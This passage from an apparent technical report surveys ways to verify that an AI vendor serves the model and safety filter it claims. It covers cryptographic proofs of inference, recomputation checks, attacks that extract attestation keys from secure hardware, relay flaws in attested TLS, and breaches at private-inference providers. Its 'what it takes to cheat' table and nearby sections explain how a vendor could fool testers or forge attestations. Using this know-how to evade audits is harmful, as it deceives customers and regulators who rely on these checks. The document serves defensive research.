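ALICE then has to express the model's computation as a circuit, a large set of equations. If part of the model multiplies the inputs 5 and 4 by the weights 3 and −2 and adds the results, the equation is 3 × 5 + (−2) × 4 = 7. Steps that don't reduce to adding and multiplying become look-ups in a fixed table. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and a 16,384-token text, Solberg's circuit has about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion look-ups.

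The arithmetic in these equations wraps around at a large prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433. If ALICE added that number to a result, the result would be wrong but the equation would still hold, so the circuit also has to limit the size of the numbers.

Checking every equation would take at least as long as running the model, so the proof system combines them into polynomials and tests those at random points. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If the test point comes from a set of q values, a false claim passes with a probability of at most:

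d / q

Solberg uses roughly 2¹²⁴ possible points for this part of the proof. With that many points and a degree of one million, that chance is less than one in 10³¹. ALICE can't pick a convenient point because the point comes from a hash of everything it has already put in the proof.

Finally, the customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer, without needing the weights or any special hardware. The customer still has to trust the software, since a mistake in the circuit or the checking program could make it accept a false proof.

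### Proving times

Until recently, researchers mostly demonstrated these proofs on small models. According to Solberg, the system that Qu, Sun and colleagues describe in *zkGPT* took about 22 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system at 526 seconds for only 16 tokens on GPT-2 Large, using 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Proving took 388 seconds and verifying took 2.4 seconds.

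Two systems released in November 2026 handle much larger models. Solberg's system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, and 398 seconds to prove 16,384 tokens. Across the lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens was about 141 megabytes and took 19 seconds to verify on one processor core.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other system, FlashProve. Solberg reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU, it proves about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text. This ratio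 and Solberg's use different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show which system is more efficient.

FlashProve is also further from everyday use than the figure of 111 tokens per second suggests, because most of those tokens are context. By default, each proof takes about nine seconds of GPU time and checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow the 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

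FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it picks its words, and it accepts a shortened reply as a complete one. ALICE could therefore cut off a closing sentence that told customers to see a licensed adviser, and the proof would still be valid. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stops. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Neither system can yet check the whole reply and keep the weights secret.

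At these speeds, proving a safety score is much more realistic than proving every answer. Proving 500 test answers at 92.5 seconds each would take one GPU about 13 hours. A service with a million such requests a day would need more than 1,000 GPUs working constantly on proofs. South and colleagues' approach has a weakness as a safety test because ALICE could train its model on the public inputs, whereas Attestable Audits keeps the questions secret.

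### The model that the proof covers

Proofs work with exact integers, but ordinary AI services use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each step. Sable and FlashProve therefore both produce proofs for an integer version of the model, which behaves differently from the original. On a set of Wikipedia text, the most likely next token in Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched that of the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Solberg's version scored 81.8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 83.2% for the original. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

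These figures don't measure whether the integer version refuses the same harmful requests, so ALICE would have to test the same version it serves, as with a compressed model. The integer version need not be much slower to serve. Solberg's serving program generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version for one user, and at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 users at once.

Song's alternative keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves only a random sample of its computation. If half the computation is wrong, ten samples would detect this 99.9% of the time, by the formula given earlier for an auditor's check questions. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups because a dishonest vendor could discard failed proofs and try again, and the system accounts for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts.

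The default settings guarantee detection only if at least half the computation or half the answer's tokens break the rules. ALICE could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song aims mainly at vendors who save money by running a cheaper model, which changes most of the computation. A vendor that changed "risky" to "safe" would save no money, and the proof could easily fail to detect the change. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. The approach is also at an early stage, and its prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

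### Rerunning a vendor's answers

Recomputation needs much less computing power than a cryptographic proof, because the checker only has to run the model. The checker can also process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it word by word.

Checking a vendor's output by recomputation is difficult because rerunning the same model on the same prompt often produces different text, even when the vendor is honest. Floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its top-scoring token.

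*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead. As the model writes, the vendor records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, with their positions, and compresses them into a short fingerprint. Such fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the fingerprint, allowing for small numerical differences.

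In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compression. When they instead calibrated a detector for each model, they could detect 4-bit compression from TOPLOC's fingerprints within a few tokens. This suggests that the fingerprints hold enough information and that the fixed threshold causes the missed detections.

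More seriously, a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. ALICE's marketing department could write an answer, run it through the approved model and obtain a valid fingerprint. A vendor trying to cut costs would gain little from this because it would still have to run the full model, but a vendor trying to deceive might think it worth the expense.

### Checking the random choices

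Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, deals with this problem by making the random choices repeatable. The vendor and the checker share a seed, a number from which a computer generates the same sequence of random numbers every time. For each possible next token i, both calculate:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓ is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature and g is the random number from the seed. The model should choose the token with the highest z. The checker subtracts the z of the vendor's token from the highest z it calculated.

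Suppose the checker calculates 3.2 for "risky" and 2.6 for "safe". The difference is zero if the vendor's answer uses "risky" and 0.6 if it uses "safe". Rounding errors usually change the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so an honest vendor should rarely have large differences. The checker sets a threshold by measuring honest runs on several kinds of hardware, then flags a vendor whose average difference is clearly higher.

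In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit compressed model from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. Detecting milder compression, applied only to the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A related method, Activation-DiFR, needed two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. Like TOPLOC, it compares internal values, so it can't show that the model wrote the text.

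The method was less reliable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs varied more. Across different GPUs, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One honest software set-up differed from the reference about as much as the mildly compressed model did, and the researchers left that set-up out of the main comparison. A checker has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable, or an honest vendor could fail the check.

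When a vendor uses a substitute model for only some requests, rerunning answers should work much better than the statistical tests described earlier. If ALICE used a 4-bit model for 20% of its answers, a checker who picked 20 answers at random would have a 98.8% chance of including at least one from that model. If the answers were a few hundred tokens long, that one answer would probably be enough to reveal the compression. This assumes ALICE can't predict which answers the checker will pick.

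### Who can use each method

| Method | Does the checker need the weights? | What must the vendor do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FlashProve | No | Commit to an integer model and produce proofs |
| Solberg's Sable | No, but repeated proofs would reveal them | Commit to an integer model, serve it and produce proofs |
| Ong and colleagues' TOPLOC | Yes | Record fingerprints as the model runs |
| Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR | Yes | Use an agreed seed, or allow requests at temperature zero |

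Customers can already use Token-DiFR to check a company that hosts an open-weight model. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the random choices, and compare the company's answers with those from their own copy of the model. Customers of a closed model would need an auditor or regulator with access to the weights to run the check.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise in which the checker holds only a commitment. The vendor reveals the values and weights along a sampled path through the model, and the checker verifies them in about 12 milliseconds. Each check reveals some of the vendor's weights, which may deter a company with a valuable model.

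Like an attestation, a valid proof or a successful rerun doesn't show that the model is safe or that other customers get the same one. The proof may also leave out the guardrail. For example, the first version of Song's system doesn't cover separate safety classifiers, although a vendor could commit to one as its own model.

To check the service as a whole, a regulator could recompute a random sample of ALICE's logged answers, but ALICE could leave some answers out of the log. The regulator could detect the omissions only if customers kept their own copies.

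### Is the technology ready?

In September 2026, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proof of inference as "Requires R&D", a rating for technologies that lack key components and are roughly five to ten years away. Ansari argues that demonstrations exist only for small models and that the extra computing makes proofs for the most advanced models commercially unrealistic.

Researchers have now produced proofs for runs of models with 32 billion and 400 billion parameters, so the first reason is out of date. The second still holds for a busy service, because proving takes roughly 40 to 90 times as long as running the model. Constantin (2026) calls even this advance "intermediate progress" in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

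Ansari's rating of five to ten years looks too pessimistic for occasional audits of open-weight models, since Solberg has already published working code that can prove whole replies. It is more reasonable for closed commercial models. Their vendors need a system that hides the weights, covers the complete reply and handles long conversations. They would also have to either replace the floating-point models they serve today with integer versions or accept the gaps in Song's sampling.

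## Attacks on attestation hardware and protocols

Remote attestation depends on a signing key inside a chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a report claiming that any program they choose is running, and the report will pass the customer's checks. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the hardware meant to protect such keys and the programs running alongside them. In 2026, others found flaws in how attested machines connect to customers.

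### Three attacks on server memory

The attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory. A TEE encrypts what it stores in memory, which should make intercepted traffic unreadable. But the encryption on current servers is deterministic, so identical data stored in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can recognise repetitions. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe this as a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel made the change to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

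Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to extract an attestation key from SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SC Media reports that they built their device from second-hand electronics and had the key within 45 minutes. The machine was in "fully trusted status" at the time, according to SecurityWeek, so a customer would have had no reason to reject its attestation reports.

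Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It worked against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In its security notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD credits the Leuven researchers and says that such an attack could compromise a protected machine's integrity as well as its secrecy. Integrity matters most to customers of the fictional vendor ALICE, because if someone can alter a protected machine's memory after startup, the measurement may no longer describe the filter that is running.

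Those two attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5, so it can be used against the newest TEEs, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

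On Intel servers with fully updated software, the team extracted the key on which all of a machine's attestations depend, which let them sign false SGX or TDX reports on any computer. On AMD servers, they recovered signing keys that belonged to a program inside a protected virtual machine. The AMD result is narrower because those keys let an attacker impersonate the program but not forge reports about other software.

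The team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, backed by a forged Intel report. This let them run GPU work without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's checks, and they did not need to break NVIDIA's chips to do it. One of the applications they defeated this way was a front end for a language model, which is very close to what ALICE sells. A vendor could use the same attack to show every customer a valid attestation for a filtered model while answering them from an ordinary server without the filter.

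### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but say physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the published lists of attacks a product is designed to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. The table also includes the BadRAM attack, which some of the Battering RAM researchers disclosed in late 2024, and a later problem in AMD's firmware.

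| Attack | Affected systems | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors | AMD released firmware updates and recommended memory modules with locked configuration data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
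| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, NVIDIA's GPU mode through forged Intel reports | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| Code execution in AMD's security processor | AMD SEV-SNP on several EPYC generations | AMD: out of scope, but it released fixes from December 2025 |

The BadRAM attack cost less than $10 and could fake AMD attestation reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD could block it with firmware. TEE.fail is harder to fix because the weakness is in how the chip encrypts memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct this with an update to existing processors, so the team expects such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

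The makers' position is reasonable for the use they had in mind. A hospital that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company worries about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a curious administrator. The cloud company guards the building, and it would lose a lot of business if customers caught its staff attaching devices to servers.

A customer checking ALICE has a different problem, because ALICE is the party being checked and may also own the server. If so, it can open the machine at any time and work on it for as long as it needs. It might not have to tamper with the servers that answer customers, since a key taken from one Intel machine can sign reports for others. Chuang and colleagues describe the same problem in blockchain networks, where strangers run the servers and the TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust them.

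Descriptions of TEEs can obscure this limit. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) defines a TEE as an environment that keeps data from unauthorised parties, which could include the infrastructure's owner or "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". The paper later adds that guarantees vary with the hardware vendor's threat model, but a buyer who read only the definition would expect protection that Intel and AMD explicitly decline to promise.

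### Attacks by the host's software

Chip makers do promise to protect a virtual machine from a malicious host, meaning the operator's own software on the same server, but researchers have broken that protection too. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP from a USENIX Security 2026 paper. The attack gave a malicious host full access to a protected machine's memory and could forge the machine's attestation reports. It succeeded every time and needed neither physical access nor any code inside the protected machine.

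AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another reported attack, in which a malicious host could undermine the integrity of protected machines by changing a system setting. AMD can't dismiss these attacks as physical tampering. They are also more convenient than TEE.fail for a vendor that runs its own servers, because they need no equipment.

A customer's verifier can at least refuse machines that lack the latest security updates, but it has to check for them properly. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's service, it found that the software accepted the update level reported by AMD's firmware, which compromised firmware could have falsified. Meta now compares the reported level with a certificate signed by AMD, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

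### Proving where the machine is

If a TEE can't withstand attacks by its owner, a customer can ask for evidence that someone else has custody of it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting two kinds of check. One verifies that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre. The stricter one accepts only listed processors that are known to be in secure locations. With such a list, the customer would reject signatures made with a key that ALICE had extracted from a server in its own office, because that server's chip wouldn't be listed.

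*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a related scheme, in which a machine proves that it belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. The scheme relies on that organisation being honest, so it works well if ALICE rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because ALICE would then need help from the company's staff to carry out a physical attack.

It works much less well when the vendor is the cloud company. Trail of Bits found that the attestation for Meta's service wasn't tied to Meta's own machines, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised servers in a log run by Cloudflare. This stops an outsider from impersonating Meta with a key from another AMD server, but it doesn't stop Meta from tampering with a listed server. Meta's paper cites industry-standard physical security at its data centres, which protects against intruders but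 not against Meta. AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits used, also require customers to trust Amazon.

Customers could also ask for evidence from several independent types of TEE, so that a break in one maker's design would not be enough. However, TEE.fail defeated a language-model application that already used evidence from both Intel and NVIDIA. Forging Intel's part was enough because nothing else proved that the two chips were in the same computer. Having independent machines each run the filter and attest the same verdict would be stronger. Even then, a vendor that owned all the machines could attack each in turn, and Battering RAM worked on both Intel's and AMD's designs.

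### A genuine machine at the wrong end of the line

Even if the chip is uncompromised, a customer needs to know that its connection ends at the machine that supplied the evidence. Most internet connections use TLS, a protocol in which two computers agree on encryption keys in a handshake and then exchange data. Attested TLS adds the TEE's signed evidence to this process.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed Intel's version (RA-TLS) and a draft under discussion at the IETF. Both send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate that identifies a server. The customer learns what software is running but not whose machine it is, and an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. ALICE's bank might connect to a machine that runs the right software but is controlled by the wrong party.

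A second analysis, *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, accepted at the ESORICS 2026 security conference), found that an attacker can also relay evidence. It examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. None of the seven guaranteed that the evidence came from the machine holding the keys that encrypt the customer's data. The customer can therefore verify a genuine TEE while sending questions to another computer.

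The underlying problem is that the attestation evidence arrives during the handshake, before the two sides have settled the final encryption keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) urges developers to send it after the handshake instead, when they can tie it to those keys.

To carry out the attack, an attacker must first obtain the temporary private key that the TEE uses for the connection, according to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), which reproduces the official entry for the flaw (CVE-2026-33697). *TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, this requires a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues say that physical access isn't necessary, because a key might also leak through faulty software or be predictable. They cite a defect that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return poor random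 numbers while reporting success, though they accept that this doesn't prove any particular attested TLS product was compromised.

Most outsiders would find it hard to get that key. A vendor with its own servers would have a better chance, since TEE.fail recovered signing keys from inside a protected AMD machine. However, a connection key may exist only briefly, leaving less time to extract it. Reviewers of ALICE's public code should look closely at how it creates and protects its keys.

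Proof-of-Guardrail and Attestable Audits sign each answer, which gives customers some protection against a substitute server. Such a server could read the customer's question, but it couldn't produce a valid statement for its own answer without the chip's signing key.

### Fixes and disputes over attested TLS

Sardar and his co-authors reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025 and to the IETF in January 2026. According to Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs*, the findings cover Cocos AI's own product, Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a demonstration version from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The dates below come mostly from the draft by Sardar and his colleagues, so they reflect their view of who has fixed what.

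| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Publicly acknowledged the flaw in February 2026 and published a security advisory in March |
| The consortium's demonstration version | Archived on 22 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July; the finders still considered it vulnerable in September |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July and moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
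| Meta's Private Processing | The finders still considered it vulnerable in September |

Meta had already fixed a simpler problem by adding a nonce to its attestation evidence, which had none before the Trail of Bits audit. A relay can still pass each new nonce to the genuine machine and get a new signature. Meta's October 2026 paper still describes evidence tied to a nonce and the server's public key, which is one of seven combinations that Sardar and colleagues list as insecure.

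Companies differ on how much the flaw matters. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for the security company Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) accepts the finding but says the flaw affects one way of connecting to a TEE and leaves the hardware's guarantees intact. Anjuna sells an alternative design, so it has an interest in this argument, but the distinction is correct.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the technology. They point out that CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 5.3 for BadRAM. WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores because the makers exclude physical attacks, so the lack of a score doesn't mean these attacks are harmless. The scores are a poor guide to which flaw a dishonest vendor would find most useful.

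Further inspection has also found ordinary mistakes. In August 2026, Cocos AI published an advisory that its software could accept AMD attestation evidence that lacked the data identifying the connection. Edgeless Systems disclosed that the rules its product generates don't detect every substitution of a software image. The second flaw is particularly relevant to safety claims because the main reason to use attestation is to detect substituted software.

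The vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026. A successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds another check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later check may prevent relays but makes the earlier one pointless. Their document is itself a draft that the IETF has not endorsed. According to SC Media UK, the responsible working group is adding formal verification, the kind of mathematical analysis that exposed the flaw, to its standards process.

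*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, which would not require companies to rewrite their services. The design attests that the server's contribution to the connection's keys came from inside the protected machine, and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

### What it takes to cheat

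Behavioural tests are still much easier to evade than attestation, despite the attacks described above. A vendor can give testers better treatment than other users with software it already runs and no special equipment.

| Way of cheating | What the vendor needs | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Give recognised testers a better service | A way to recognise them and ordinary routing software | Code and logs that the vendor controls; different results if a disguised test follows |
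| Send some requests to a cheaper model | Ordinary routing software | Internal records; often too little for an outside test to detect |
| Attest a guardrail that works badly | A guardrail that customers or their reviewer will accept | Published code that anyone can test |
| Forge attestations with an extracted key | Physical access to a suitable server, control of its operating system, expertise and under $1,000 of equipment | Reports that pass every signature check; a chip that is missing from the approved list, if there is one |
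| Relay evidence from a genuine machine | A product with the flaw and the private key for the connection | A connection that looks valid; no valid signature on a substituted answer, if the service signs answers |

The easiest way to defeat attestation is usually to bypass it. ALICE could choose a weak guardrail or call an unattested model from attested code, and every signature would still be genuine. Anyone who reads the published program can see both choices, whereas only people inside ALICE can see a rule that sends suspected testers to a better model. ALICE could hide the change by forging the attestation, but that would take a hardware or protocol attack, which adds work and risk.

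There is also better evidence that companies manipulate what testers see than that they forge attestations. Meta removed scam advertisements that it expected regulators to find, and some resellers served models other than the ones they advertised. The attestation attacks described here are researchers' demonstrations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because so few AI vendors offer attestation that hardly any have had a reason to forge it, and a successful forgery would be hard to notice.

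Cheating on a behavioural test would also be easier to explain away to an investigator than faking an attestation. A vendor caught sending testers to another model could blame an experiment or a routing error, and it might be telling the truth. A vendor would struggle to find an innocent explanation for an interposer in its server or a signing key copied out of a chip. Its customers would hold signed reports naming a program that never ran, although they would probably need an insider or a seized server to learn that the reports were false.

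## Attested AI services in operation

Several companies already run AI models for the public inside attested machines, mostly to assure users that nobody at the provider can read their prompts. This is called private inference. A bank buying from the fictional vendor ALICE instead needs assurance that a particular filter checked the answer it received.

### Who offers attestation

Meta's Private Processing adds AI features such as message summaries to WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a model needs the unencrypted text to summarise them. According to Trail of Bits, Meta therefore runs the model on protected AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, in a system meant to keep the text from Meta. Apple introduced a similar service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple's devices send data only to servers that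 attest to running publicly listed software. Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

Smaller companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, use TEEs to stand out from other hosts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that they use attestation to back up their promise of zero data retention, which means not keeping prompts and answers after processing them. Most hosts ask customers to trust them on this, but with attestation anyone can read the published code to see whether it stores prompts.

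The biggest AI vendors had not reached this point by May 2026. Ansari examined documentation from AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, saved on 22 May. AWS and Google rent out machines with TEEs, but neither offered attested answers through the services that sell access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no confidential inference at all. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure, treating it as OpenAI's models with Microsoft's controls.

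Ansari's four-point readiness scale runs from technology already in commercial production to purely academic ideas. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Attested inference got the second-best rating, for technology about two to three years away. Ansari attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions, since the technology already exists.

The second rater disagreed with Ansari twice, by one point each time, and neither disagreement concerned attested inference. Ansari also reports the raters' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. The second rater scored only seven mechanisms, too few for either figure to mean much. This matters little for the finding that no vendor offered attested inference, because that finding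 rests on product documents, which anyone can check, rather than on a score.

The finding may soon be out of date. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on the subject, but these gave customers no running service to check.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Most hosts offer no attestation, so customers have had little way of knowing whether hosts keep their privacy promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested those promises. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are planted secrets that raise an alarm when somebody uses them. The tokens were unique web links and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each appeared in only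 one prompt, so the researchers could tell from any attempt to use it which prompt somebody had read.

The researchers found that attackers had broken into three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker took every test request sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker was evidently copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Some of the stolen test requests carried a zero-retention flag.

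Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers on one marketplace for AI services turned on logging and collected customers' prompts. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese company MiniMax has since said that its security monitoring extracted links from some forwarded requests and opened some of those links. MiniMax says it has disabled this on the routes it has confirmed and found no sign of other disclosure in the requests it checked.

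According to The Hacker News, the researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That much added text could easily change how a model responds to dangerous requests.

Planting secrets in prompts is a form of behavioural test. Use of a planted secret is very convincing evidence that someone stole the prompt, but non-use is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because a thief can read the prompt and ignore the keys without leaving a trace. The method also doesn't work for filters, because switching one off affects only the answers, whereas a stolen prompt can be detected elsewhere on the internet.

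### The removal of Phala

OpenRouter, the reseller discussed earlier, passed requests to some of these providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), dated 22 November, reports that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It had not named the three providers by 1 December. They may not be the three that attackers broke into, because OpenRouter was also responding to evidence that some providers had ignored their own data policies.

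Miller reports that one of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based private inference. OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and that traffic stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter also links to a Phala incident report, but this is weaker evidence because the same list includes notices from Together AI and Novita.

A TEE is supposed to keep prompts secret even from the provider, but an attacker stole prompts from Phala. According to Miller, the attacker did not have to break the hardware, because the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and the TEE's protection was not in use. The attacker also needed access to Phala's other systems, and got it through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with production traffic passing through software left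 in bypass mode.

Miller concludes that a TEE used properly should have stopped the theft. That seems right if the account of the cause is complete, but it doesn't help Phala's customers, who had chosen the company for a protection that was switched off. A customer could have caught this by checking the attestation before each request, if the bypass mode changed the measurement. Many customers probably never checked. Phala had promoted its OpenRouter launch as giving developers confidential models with "zero workflow changes", and checking attestations would have required a change.

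Miller also notes that TEE-based providers handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the three providers removed. But one company is too small a sample to show that TEE-based providers are less secure than others.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier incident of a different kind. A flaw in the management system around the secure hardware allowed unauthorised changes to some customers' protected machines, and an attacker used it to install a startup script that may have read the customers' stored secrets. Phala found and patched the flaw on 1 June. In what appears to be a fuller account of the same flaw, the company says that secrets on the affected machines were exposed but that the TEE and the attestation chain were not affected.

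### A flaw inside the protected machine

The breach at NEAR AI, which supplies private inference to the Brave browser's AI assistant, is more worrying for anyone who relies on attestation, because the faulty software was inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models, and could then run code on one server. On 8 November the attacker could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations or uploaded files in its Private Chat product, but the attacker did take account details for about 100 users and chat histories from 18 agents running outside the TEE.

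Miller traces the breach to two mistakes. NEAR AI had never set a password for some of SGLang's control functions, and a bug in its own proxy, the program that receives outside requests, let the attacker reach them. Attestation could have identified both programs without giving any warning of these flaws. It also might not have revealed the intrusion, which happened after startup. If ALICE's filter had been running on such a server, the same attacker might have been able to bypass it while the bank still saw a matching hash.

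An outside company, teemoon, had come close to finding the problem. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI released from July onwards. In August it noted that the control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. It missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that one of the functions could run code. Teemoon could do this review because the code was public, but the review did not prevent the attack.

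### Outside reviews

The most informative published review is the one Trail of Bits did for Meta. The firm found 28 issues in Private Processing, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were low-severity or informational, and explained why for each.

Two of the flaws would be just as serious for a safety claim. The system loaded some settings after the TEE had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run extra code without changing the attestation. The measurement also left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware the machine has. An attacker who controlled the host could have used false tables to read protected memory, and the attestation would still have looked normal. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables as the machine starts.

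Trail of Bits regards these as faults in how Meta built the system, not in TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It also found that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce Meta's software images. The audit did not settle every question about the design, since the attested TLS flaw described earlier also affects Meta's system.

Smaller providers have had less scrutiny. ExpressVPN commissioned the German security firm Cure53 to review ExpressAI, its TEE-based assistant. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) has a scope that includes the code for the enclave and its attestation, the encryption keys, and the settings of the underlying Amazon servers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, a 2025 review of a shared component called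 dstack. He knows of no private-inference provider that pays outsiders a bounty for finding flaws in this software.

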